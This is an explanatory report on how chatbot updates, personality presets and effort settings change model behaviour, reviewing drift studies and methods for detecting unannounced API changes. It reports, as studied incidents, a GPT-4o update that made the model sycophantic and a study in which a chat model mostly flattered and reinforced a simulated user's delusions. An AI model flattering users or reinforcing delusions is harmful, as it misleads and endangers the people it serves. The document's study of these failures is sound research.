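Before release, the update scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy, and it released the update based on the test and comparison results. Once the problem was clear, OpenAI first edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version of the model.

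The live comparison was poorly suited to catching this fault. People tend to like flattery in the moment, so a test of what users prefer will favor a flattering model, just as training on thumbs-up ratings will. A test of whether the model still disagreed with users who were wrong could have caught it. Users could write instructions asking for less praise, but they had no named setting that would restore the old default.

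OpenAI made a smaller reversal in June 2025. It had released a new snapshot of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, to improve the length of responses, but withdrew it in less than a week because automated monitoring detected more content flags. OpenAI did not explain how the length change and the flags were connected, but the episode shows that an update aimed at length can come with changes in what a model will write.

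### Word limits in Claude Code

Anthropic introduced styles in its Claude app in November 2024, adding presets called Concise, Explanatory and Formal alongside the normal default. It has explained a brevity instruction in Claude Code, which users had not chosen, in much more detail than these presets.

Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. Anthropic considers this useful on hard problems, but it uses more tokens. To shorten the output, Anthropic trained the model to be briefer, changed how the product displays thinking, and added a system prompt line that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail.

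Anthropic tested the prompt internally for several weeks, saw no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released the change with Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026. While investigating complaints about Claude Code, it then removed one line of the prompt at a time and retested to see what each line did, using a broader set of evaluations. One of these evaluations showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

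The drop plausibly occurs because the model works through a task partly in the text it writes between tool calls. It may write down what a file contains or why one fix is better than another, and later steps can build on that text. With 25 words, the model has to leave some of this out. Anthropic does not offer this explanation, but it fits the company's remark that verbosity makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems.

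The loss appeared in one evaluation, and Anthropic does not say whether 3 percent means percentage points or a share of the earlier score. It also says the line caused the loss in combination with other changes to the prompt. A loss of this size is easy to miss. If two versions each attempt 500 tasks and both have a true success rate of 70 percent, their scores will typically differ by about 3 points by chance alone.

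Anthropic wrote the line while preparing for Opus 4.7, but it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since promised to restrict changes meant for one model to that model, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it edits Claude Code's system prompt.

### Does a preset leave capability the same?

OpenAI has repeatedly told users that personalities affect only style. When GPT-5.1 launched, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that the model has the same capabilities under the default and every preset. The help page similarly says that personalities don't change what ChatGPT "can or cannot do" or its safety rules.

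This is true in that a preset does not swap the model or remove its tools. But people who pick a preset mostly care how good the answers are, and the Claude Code case shows that an instruction about length can make them worse. Efficient is the preset most at risk of this, since it calls for direct answers without extra words. A short answer can omit a condition the user needed, or leave the model less room to work something out in the reply.

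The effect is probably smaller in ChatGPT. OpenAI does not describe Efficient as having a word limit, and it says that personalities don't apply to the code a user asks for. A model that thinks at length before answering can also give a short reply without reasoning less. But neither Simo nor the help page gives test scores for each preset. OpenAI could measure the effect by running the same evaluations under each one and publishing the differences, and it would have to repeat them for every new model.

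### Drift within a conversation

A style can also drift during a single chat. Simo acknowledged that this sometimes happened to personalities users defined in custom instructions, and said that GPT-5.1 would stick to such instructions more reliably.

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, built an experiment to measure this. They had a model write 100 scripts, each consisting of 100 user messages, about entertainment, finance, mental health and medicine. They sent the scripts to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered every script three times: once in its default style, once with a system prompt asking for sarcasm, and once with one asking for a cold, impersonal manner. This produced 90,000 replies. Another model, which the researchers had calibrated against human ratings, scored each reply for qualities such as empathic language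 and human-like self-presentation.

The user's messages are identical in all three conditions, so differences between the replies can be attributed to the system prompt. If the cold replies grow warmer from message 1 to message 100, the style is slipping back toward the default. Reani and colleagues treat this as a sign of how much control the provider keeps over a model's manner. They reason that if a system prompt can't maintain a style, a user's weaker customization probably can't either. The fixed scripts make the comparison clean but less realistic, since a real user would react to a sarcastic reply.

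Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied real work instead. They gathered 57 long sessions, most of them programming, from 29 people who used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. To test a model's manner without disturbing a session, they copied the conversation up to some point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language, and then discarded the copy. They also asked the question after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the usual impersonal manner of an assistant. Their measure is

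drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

In one case, the model scored 3 after the filler for saying it had no preferences, and 0 after the real session for choosing Python.

Ding and colleagues compared 23 models on one session of 1,242 turns, and 17 had a drift gap of at least 0.30 points. Among the models measured at all 12 points in the session, the average gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. The drift often appeared by the first measurement instead of building gradually, and it usually persisted after compaction, in which the tool condenses earlier parts of the session to save space. One short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they tested this way.

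On some models, the drift affected more than tone. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single command and nothing else, these models were more likely to add other text, and gave longer replies, if the real session came before the request. However, the comparison of 23 models rests on one session, and judge models agreed only moderately on the scores, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Simple measures that need no judge, such as reply length and the number of hedging phrases, showed the same shift.

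These studies hold the model fixed while the conversation grows. In the notation P(response | prompt, v, L), the prompt changes, but the version v and the label L do not. Someone who compares the eightieth reply in an old chat with the first reply in a new one could therefore mistake drift within a conversation for a model update. Drift and updates can also happen together. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, which then had GPT-5.1's earlier replies in their context as examples of how to write.

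As with effort levels, isolating the effect of an update means changing only the model version. Anthropic's ablation came close to this. It tested one brevity instruction on two successive models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and found the same 3 percent loss in performance on both. But Anthropic did not publish how much shorter the instruction made each model's replies, which a user would need to know to tell whether "concise" had kept its meaning.

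## What did the first studies of changing chatbot APIs show?

Users complained that chatbots had become worse before effort levels and personality menus existed. By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had declined since its release in March, but OpenAI denied making it worse. That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published the first widely read measurements, which many people took as proof of the decline.

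The three researchers compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. They gave both models math problems, sensitive questions, opinion surveys, programming exercises, medical exam questions and visual puzzles, among other tasks. For each task, they recorded a main score, the length of the replies, and how often a model's two snapshots gave different answers to the same question.

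The last measure shows changes that don't appear in the scores. On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

### The prime number test

The result that drew the most attention came from the first version of the paper. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and its accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. A model could therefore score 100 percent by always answering yes, or zero by always answering no, without checking any of the numbers.

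Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. Even when a model wrote out its reasoning, it typically listed the possible factors and declared that none divided the number, without doing the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only the favored guess had changed.

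Chen and colleagues added composite numbers to the test in a revised version of the paper, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in the later version of the model. If half the numbers were composite, 51 percent is about what a model would get by calling every number composite. The March score is harder to explain as guessing, because if that version still got 97.6 percent of the primes right, it must also have got about 70 percent of the composites.

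The choice of composites probably accounts for the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so none could be identified as composite from its last digit. The composites in the revised paper included 16,450 and 9,175, which the March version of GPT-4 correctly rejected as divisible by 2 and 5. It could apparently do the easy checks, while the June version usually answered without showing any work. GPT-4 did get worse at sorting ordinary numbers into primes and composites between March and June, but by far less than the first version of the paper suggested.

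### Capability and behavior

Narayanan and Kapoor based their critique on the difference between capability, which is what a model can do, and behavior, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in pre-training, which takes months and which developers don't repeat for the same model. Developers then regularly fine-tune the model, which is cheaper and shapes how it behaves. So a model's behavior should vary a good deal over time while its capabilities stay much the same. The division is less neat now that developers also use later stages of training to improve reasoning, but a drop in a score can still come from a change in either capability or behavior.

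Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems, told them to produce only code, and submitted each reply unchanged to an automatic judge. The judge accepted 52 percent of GPT-4's replies in March and 10 percent in June. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window but stop it from running.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper had not checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues later stripped out the extra text, the June version solved 70 percent of the problems and the March version still solved 52 percent. GPT-4 had become better at these problems but worse at following the instruction to write only code.

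Some of the other changes look like deliberate policy. GPT-4 directly answered 21 percent of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 percent in June. Its average reply to them shrank from 652 characters to 141, partly because it no longer explained its refusals. Its response rate on a survey of 1,506 opinion questions fell from 97.6 percent to 22.1 percent. It could still pick an option, but often replied instead that it had no personal opinions.

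### What survives the critique

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted that a change in behavior can harm users even if the capability is intact, because people work hard to find prompts that suit their tasks and those prompts can stop working after an update. Software built on the API is more vulnerable, because a program can't work around unexpected formatting as a person can.

In one extreme case, Chen and colleagues tested instruction following by asking GPT-4 whether a paragraph contained numbers and telling it to answer yes or no in square brackets. Compliance fell from 99.5 percent to 0.5 percent because the June version wrote "[Yes]" where the March version had written "[yes]". Most people wouldn't notice the capital letter, but a program that looks for the lowercase word would fail nearly every time.

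Changes in formatting can also exaggerate a model's improvement. In a test where GPT-4 had to search Wikipedia through a standard software tool, its score rose from 1.2 percent to 37.8 percent. Part of that gain may be due to format, because the earlier March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form the tool couldn't read.

The paper didn't support the rumor that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 on purpose to save money, and Zaharia confirmed that the researchers weren't suggesting it. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

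### What an instruction was worth

The experiment on happy numbers is the most informative about named settings, but it has had much less attention than the one on primes. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers lay in a short interval, both with and without an instruction to think step by step. These are GPT-4's scores.

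| Version | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% | 56.6 points |
| June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% | 3.2 points |

Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better than the March version. With it, the March version wrote about 2,160 characters per reply and worked out the answer, while the June version wrote about 10 characters and mostly guessed, so the instruction had almost stopped working. Because the June version didn't write out the steps, we don't know whether it could still have solved the problems that way.

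In 2023, asking a model to reason step by step was roughly equivalent to choosing a higher thinking level today. Chen and colleagues tested both versions of GPT-4 with and without this instruction, so they could see how its effect had changed. Testing only with the instruction would have shown a collapse in mathematics performance, while testing only without it would have shown a small improvement.

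### Testing prompts again after an update

Software developers run regression tests after each update to check that what worked before still works. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) examined what regression testing would require for language models. They had five OpenAI models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, classify comments and discussions as toxic or non-toxic. They used four prompts and two datasets, and treated each of the ten possible switches from an older model to a newer one as an update.

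Accuracy fell in 58.8 percent of the cases. The same update could also help one prompt and hurt another. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on a set of online comments fell from 76.7 to 67.1 percent with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3 to 77.4 percent with a prompt that included two examples. A developer using the gpt-3.5-turbo alias would have received this update automatically, and might have found that the prompt that worked best in March no longer did.

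An earlier update, from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, raised accuracy on the online comments by an average of 11.8 points and lowered it on discussions from GitHub, a site for programmers, by 16.8. Ma and colleagues suspected that the newer model's different training method was the cause. A shift toward answering "non-toxic", like the shift in answers about primes, would produce the same pattern. Of the 1,000 online comments, 959 were non-toxic, so a model that called everything non-toxic would score 95.9 percent, higher than any model in the study. The GitHub collection was 43 percent toxic, so a model that favored "non-toxic" would do badly there.

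Ma and colleagues also found that 10.9 percent of individual predictions went from right to wrong in an update, so a test that fails whenever any answer changes would fail almost every time. Overall accuracy is too coarse a measure, since it can rise while accuracy on one kind of input falls. They recommend testing meaningful groups of inputs, such as toxic comments about politics, and flagging a change only when a group's score moves by more than a set threshold. They also recommend recording the prompt version along with the model version, and allowing for randomness in the model's answers.

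Chen and colleagues partly accounted for randomness by running the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5. Between repeat runs, 2.8 percent of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version, compared with 27 percent between the two versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes these repeat runs as the closest published counterpart to its own test for false alarms. It also says that none of the drift studies it reviews states the smallest change that study could have detected.

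### Later studies of a single service

More recent studies have found that models changed while their names stayed the same, but many rely on few runs or can't identify the cause. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked OpenAI models for 18 months on one task, predicting a property that determines how well a material conducts electricity. GPT-4's error differed from its average by at most 9 percent, but GPT-4o's differed by 43 percent, which the paper attributes to an update on November 20, 2024.

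In *GardenBench* (2026), a daily test of hosted models, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse from July 26 to 27, 2026. On July 29, OpenAI announced changes it had made to the model after release. The timing suggests that these changes may have caused the drop, but scores on the test also vary from day to day.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and one that failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the model had silently changed, but a difference in a single function could be due to chance. The paper also found that some Claude models added explanations when told to return only code, much as GPT-4 had done three years earlier.

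*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a sharper change in results from a dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. In May 2026, eight runs showed that the grading model had a strong effect on the agents it graded. In June, eight runs of the same procedure all gave a value of exactly zero. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. The zeros could also come from a small change in output format that broke the measurement, in which case the model changed much less than the results suggest.

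Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues report the clearest change in behavior in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). They studied 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user drifted into conspiracy theories or delusions, and counted the chatbot's helpful behavior (pushing back or suggesting help) and harmful behavior (flattering the user or reinforcing the delusion). In August 2025, the model behind the API name gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In early October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

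A difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal. The August data came from an earlier project, but GPT-4o, tested on the same two occasions, hardly changed. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the ChatGPT app, although OpenAI offers that API model for evaluating how the app behaves. We may therefore learn little from API results about what a label in an app's menu does.

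### Ability, habit or compliance with the label

Researchers studying a named setting have to specify whether they are measuring ability, habit or compliance. For "concise", a test of ability would check whether the model can still give a correct short answer. A test of habit would measure how long its replies are when nobody asks for brevity, and a test of compliance would measure how much choosing "concise" shortens them. Automated monitoring in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found signs of frequent undisclosed changes across 189 endpoints, but those signs don't show how the changes affected any named setting.

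Unlike Chen, Ma, Kirgis and their colleagues, Huang (2026) varied a named setting. The finding about effort appears in a supplement to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a study of how models answer moral dilemmas. Ma and colleagues varied the prompts, and Kirgis and colleagues compared models, interfaces and dates, but not the options within a menu.

Huang tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 at "low" effort in June 2026 and repeated matching trials in August under the same model identifier. In June, the model thought before answering in 59 percent of the trials, writing 279 characters of thinking on average. In August, the same setting produced no thinking on these questions. At maximum effort, the model still produced about 80 percent as much thinking as in June, so Huang suggests that its policy on when to think had changed, not its ability to think.

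The change goes beyond the minor differences Anthropic warns a snapshot may show. Huang found no notice of it and could not identify its cause. If Anthropic kept the weights fixed, as it promises, this is what *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls version drift, in which the model stays the same but the provider delivers it differently. The paper contrasts this with product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name.

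The dilemmas were short questions with short answers, and "low" may still involve thinking on harder tasks. Other measurements from the same weeks also show that a single test could easily miss such a change. With thinking switched off, the model's tendency to favor an answer because of its position in the list fell by about half, but its overall yes-or-no bias stayed at −0.273.

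## How can outsiders detect an unannounced change?

Huang found the change at "low" effort by repeating an earlier experiment two months later. Most users have no earlier experiment to repeat, and a chatbot's answers vary even when nothing has changed. To catch a silent change, an outsider therefore has to show that the replies differ by more than they normally vary, using a test cheap enough to keep running.

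### Why the provider's codes don't settle it

Some APIs return information about the system that produced each reply. OpenAI's older API includes a code called a system fingerprint, and OpenAI has advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names from March to May 2026 and collected 69,600 codes. Each of the four names that were dated snapshots returned between 37 and 163 different codes. For all six names, the most common code appeared in less than a fifth of the replies.

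A developer who followed OpenAI's advice would have been constantly investigating possible changes. The variation probably comes from differences in hardware and serving software, many of which may not noticeably affect the replies. OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated and omits it from its newer API. Outsiders therefore have to test the replies themselves.

### Telling a change from chance

Suppose someone collects ten "concise" replies to a question in April and ten more in May, and the average length rises from 150 words to 165. To find out whether chance could explain the increase, they can run a permutation test. They mix the 20 replies together, split them at random into two groups of ten, note the difference in average length, and repeat this a thousand times. If only ten of the thousand splits produce a difference of 15 words or more, the p-value is 0.01, and chance is an unlikely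 explanation.

The tester has to decide in advance how small the p-value must be to count as a change. A threshold of 0.05 gives a false alarm in 5 percent of tests when nothing has changed. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but lowers the test's power, which is the share of real changes it catches, unless the tester collects more replies.

### Comparing replies token by token

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a permutation test for the full text of replies. An auditor collects several replies to each of a set of prompts, either from two services or from one service at two different times. For any two replies to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the old and new replies is then

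distance = average matches among old replies + average matches among new replies − 2 × average matches between old and new

If nothing has changed, an old reply resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, so the distance is close to zero. Suppose two old replies match at 12 positions on average, two new replies at 14, and an old and a new reply at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8, and the auditor shuffles the replies between the old and new groups to see how often chance would produce a distance that large.

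In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4 percent at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The simulated changes included quantization, in which a provider stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. Gao and colleagues also slightly retrained a model on computer code and could detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles, which suggests that a change aimed at one kind of task can affect others.

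In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. Eleven endpoints differed from the originals. The test had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so chance alone would flag about 0.3 of the 31. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI passed every test. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded the company, a connection disclosed in the paper.

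Outsiders can't run the original weights of closed models such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. They have to compare new replies with ones they saved earlier, so an auditor who starts only after users complain has no baseline.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got much weaker results from the same test. It detected quantization in smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, and usually close to 5 percent, which is about the false alarm rate at the usual threshold. They also found that copies of the same model could be far apart when they ran on different serving software, so a large distance doesn't prove that a provider has replaced the model.

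### Watching the probabilities of one token

Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every token it could produce. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities, which contain much more information than the chosen token. Suppose the probability that a reply starts with "Yes" falls from 60 to 55 percent. An auditor who saw only the chosen tokens would need roughly 1,500 replies from each version to detect this reliably, but with log probabilities a few replies might be enough.

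The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and asks for a single token in reply. The auditor does this several times before and after a possible change, averages the log probability of each token in the returned lists, and calculates

S = average over tokens of |log probability before − log probability after|

If the log probabilities of three tokens average −0.4, −1.5 and −3.0 before, and −0.5, −1.3 and −3.3 after, the absolute differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. A permutation test then shows whether 0.2 is unusual. The auditor needs averages because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model is unchanged. One reason is that servers process each request together with other people's, which slightly alters the arithmetic.

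A single letter works as a prompt because further training usually changes all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts the output probabilities for almost any input. In laboratory tests on small open-weight models, the researchers could detect a single step of further training.

They then sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule was much stricter than the laboratory test, so they probably missed many small changes.

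Even so, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, slightly less than one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. But most of the monitored endpoints probably served such models, since Chutes, Nebius and Lambda, which mainly host them, accounted for 125 of the 189. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes. One of them served a GPT-4o snapshot that returned 129 different system fingerprints to Ristea and Mavroudis the following spring. The periods don't overlap, but the two results suggest that much of the variation in OpenAI's serving setup has little effect on what the model writes.

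The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can say how many of the 37 were false alarms.

The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks there impossible.

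### Prompts with two tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the text of the reply. It uses temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks the next token. Near a temperature of zero, the token with the highest score almost always wins, so a small change to the model usually leaves the output the same, except on prompts where two tokens are practically tied for the highest score.

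If the scores of the two leading tokens differ by d, and the others are far behind, the probability of the leading token at temperature T is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each one 50 percent of the time. Suppose an update pushes the scores apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the model would give the higher-scoring answer 50.25 percent of the time, and an outsider would need a very large sample to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.001, it would give that answer 99.995 percent of the time, so someone who used to get both answers about equally often would now almost always get the same one.

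To find such prompts, the auditor sends many very short ones, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one tied prompt at 73 percent of the endpoints with 1,000 candidate prompts per endpoint, and at 76 percent with 2,000. Including endpoints that had to reason before answering raised the figure to 78 percent. They could not use the method at two endpoints because the API hid the model's reasoning and therefore its first token.

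The search shows how widely the method can be used. To find out how often models change, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice the size. Two of the others may have been similar replacements.

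Each daily check used up to five prompts, with three replies to each. With so few replies, false alarms are a serious risk. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, all three replies will match in a quarter of checks, as if one answer had disappeared. With five such prompts, this would happen at least once in about 76 percent of checks. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged the differences over all the prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. This rule also excludes any fault that a provider fixes within three days.

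### Evidence that builds up over time

Frequent checks produce more false alarms. Someone who tests an endpoint every hour with a 5 percent false-alarm rate should expect more than one false alarm a day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that addresses this by accumulating evidence across checks instead of judging each one separately. Leshin and Shah work at Project VAIL, which runs the system.

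Their system sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. Together, the vectors make up a fingerprint of the endpoint's behavior. To compare a new fingerprint with the baseline, the system calculates an energy distance for each prompt and adds the results:

energy distance = 2 × average distance between old and new vectors − average distance among old vectors − average distance among new vectors

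A permutation test turns the total into a p-value. The system then uses the p-values from successive fingerprints to calculate e-values, which measure the evidence for a change. If nothing has changed, an e-value averages at most 1, and the accumulated evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. That gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An auditor who waits for the accumulated evidence to reach 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long the monitoring continues.

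That guarantee holds only if each new piece of evidence is fair given the earlier ones. Leshin and colleagues compare every new fingerprint with the same baseline until they detect a change, so an unusual baseline could bias the whole series. They don't report a false-alarm rate.

In controlled tests, researchers changed a model they hosted while a monitor took hourly fingerprints of it. The next fingerprint was enough to detect a change in model family, version, serving software or quantization. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. A slight change in a style preset might take just as long.

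Leshin and colleagues also monitored Kimi-K2, an open-weight model made by Moonshot, at several providers. In November 2025, they detected no changes at Moonshot's own endpoint, but nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra's endpoint indicated a change. In December, they detected a change at another host, Parasail. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware providers.

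### What the methods cost

Chauvin and colleagues compared methods on a benchmark of open-weight models that they had altered by known amounts. The score below is the chance that a test on an altered model gives a higher reading than a test on the original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for checking one endpoint hourly for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Score | Yearly cost |
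|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing, at temperature 0 | 0.88 | $67 |
| Model Equality Testing, as published | 0.67 | $146 |

The scores come from two versions of the benchmark, so small differences in score mean little, but the differences in cost are too large to dismiss. The comparison did not include behavioral fingerprints, which need 800 requests per check, compared with 15 for B3IT.

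None of the four papers reports a measured false-alarm rate for real endpoints, because the researchers rarely learned what the providers had done. Model Equality Testing sets its false-alarm rate in advance, but that rate covers only cases where the test reports a difference between two identical distributions. The test can also correctly detect a difference that a new model did not cause.

### Faults that leave the weights alone

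In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in the systems that serve its models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

One problem was a routing error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. Another was a misconfiguration that caused errors as models generated tokens on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It affected two Opus models for four days and Sonnet 4 for nine. The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. It affected top-k, the step that finds the most likely tokens before one is picked, and degraded Claude Haiku 3.5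 for almost two weeks.

None of these faults required a change to the weights. The same model could have been calculating reasonable probabilities while faulty software picked the wrong token. The faults also overlapped and had different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one Sonnet 4 fault from August 5 to September 4. It also says that Anthropic never intentionally reduces quality because of demand, but an outsider looking only at the replies could not have distinguished a bug from deliberate cost-cutting.

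The detection methods would probably have had mixed success. Even in the worst hour, a B3IT check of 15 requests would have included only two or three affected replies on average, too few to change the result much. If the routing error depended on request length, very short test prompts might never have been misrouted. Log-probability tracking could have missed the top-k bug if the API reported probabilities computed before the faulty step. Comparing full replies would have been more likely to reveal corrupted text, but it costs much more to do every hour.

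### What an alarm proves

An alarm is evidence that the distribution of the replies, or of the probabilities behind them, has changed. It doesn't identify the cause or show that anyone is worse off. One of the 37 changes that log-probability tracking found was probably harmless. The names of the tokens at a Chutes endpoint changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. Parasail switched hardware, which was also a real change, but users may not have noticed any difference.

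The size of a difference is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained about 39 percent of the variation in the gap between two services' accuracy on programming problems. The test would flag a model that reworded its answers, even if it had not become less accurate.

The absence of an alarm proves even less about a named setting, because these researchers monitored endpoints in one configuration and did not compare labels. If OpenAI rewrote only the prompt text behind "Friendly", a monitor that used the default personality would not raise an alarm, because its requests would never include that text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* also acknowledges that a provider could shorten replies without affecting their first token, by making the model more likely to stop early, but considers such changes rare. For someone monitoring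 "concise", though, changes in length matter most.

*Test Before You Deploy* found that tests aimed at specific risks could reveal failures that overall scores missed, which is a good reason to test each label separately. For example, someone who had monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 only at maximum effort would have seen a much smaller change than Huang found at "low".

### Running a monitor for each label

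Each of the four methods could work for named settings. The auditor would run the same prompts with each label selected, then again with no label selected, to track the default. Each label would need its own baseline.

When using Model Equality Testing, the auditor should let replies finish instead of cutting them off after 50 tokens, and compare the feature the label is supposed to control. For "concise", that feature is length. If length is the only feature compared, the distance becomes the square of the difference between the old and new average lengths. For "Friendly", the auditor could compare ratings of warmth from people or another model.

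Log-probability tracking would be a cheap way to detect edits to a preset's prompt text, because changing the model's input usually shifts the probabilities of the first output token. If they shift, the auditor could run a longer test to find out what changed. This method may not work for effort levels, because the first token may belong to hidden reasoning. If the API reports the number of thinking tokens used, the auditor can apply a permutation test to those counts instead.

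B3IT would need a new search for tied prompts under each label. Chauvin and colleagues found that a tied prompt on one model was hardly more likely than any other prompt to be tied on a different model. Changing the system prompt changes the model's input, so it would probably break many ties too.

Behavioral fingerprints use the same prompts for every label, so an auditor can also measure the distance between two labels' fingerprints. If the distance between "Friendly" and the default fell from 0.4 to 0.1 after an update, choosing "Friendly" would make much less difference than before, even if only the default had changed. Repeating the measurement after every update would show whether the label's effect relative to the default was stable.

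The pattern of alarms could help identify the cause. If every label changes on the same day, the likely cause is something they share, such as the weights or the serving software. If only one changes, the cause is more likely its own prompt text or parameter. In January 2026, records of the amount of thinking at each ChatGPT level might have shown Light, Standard and Extended dropping together while Heavy stayed the same.

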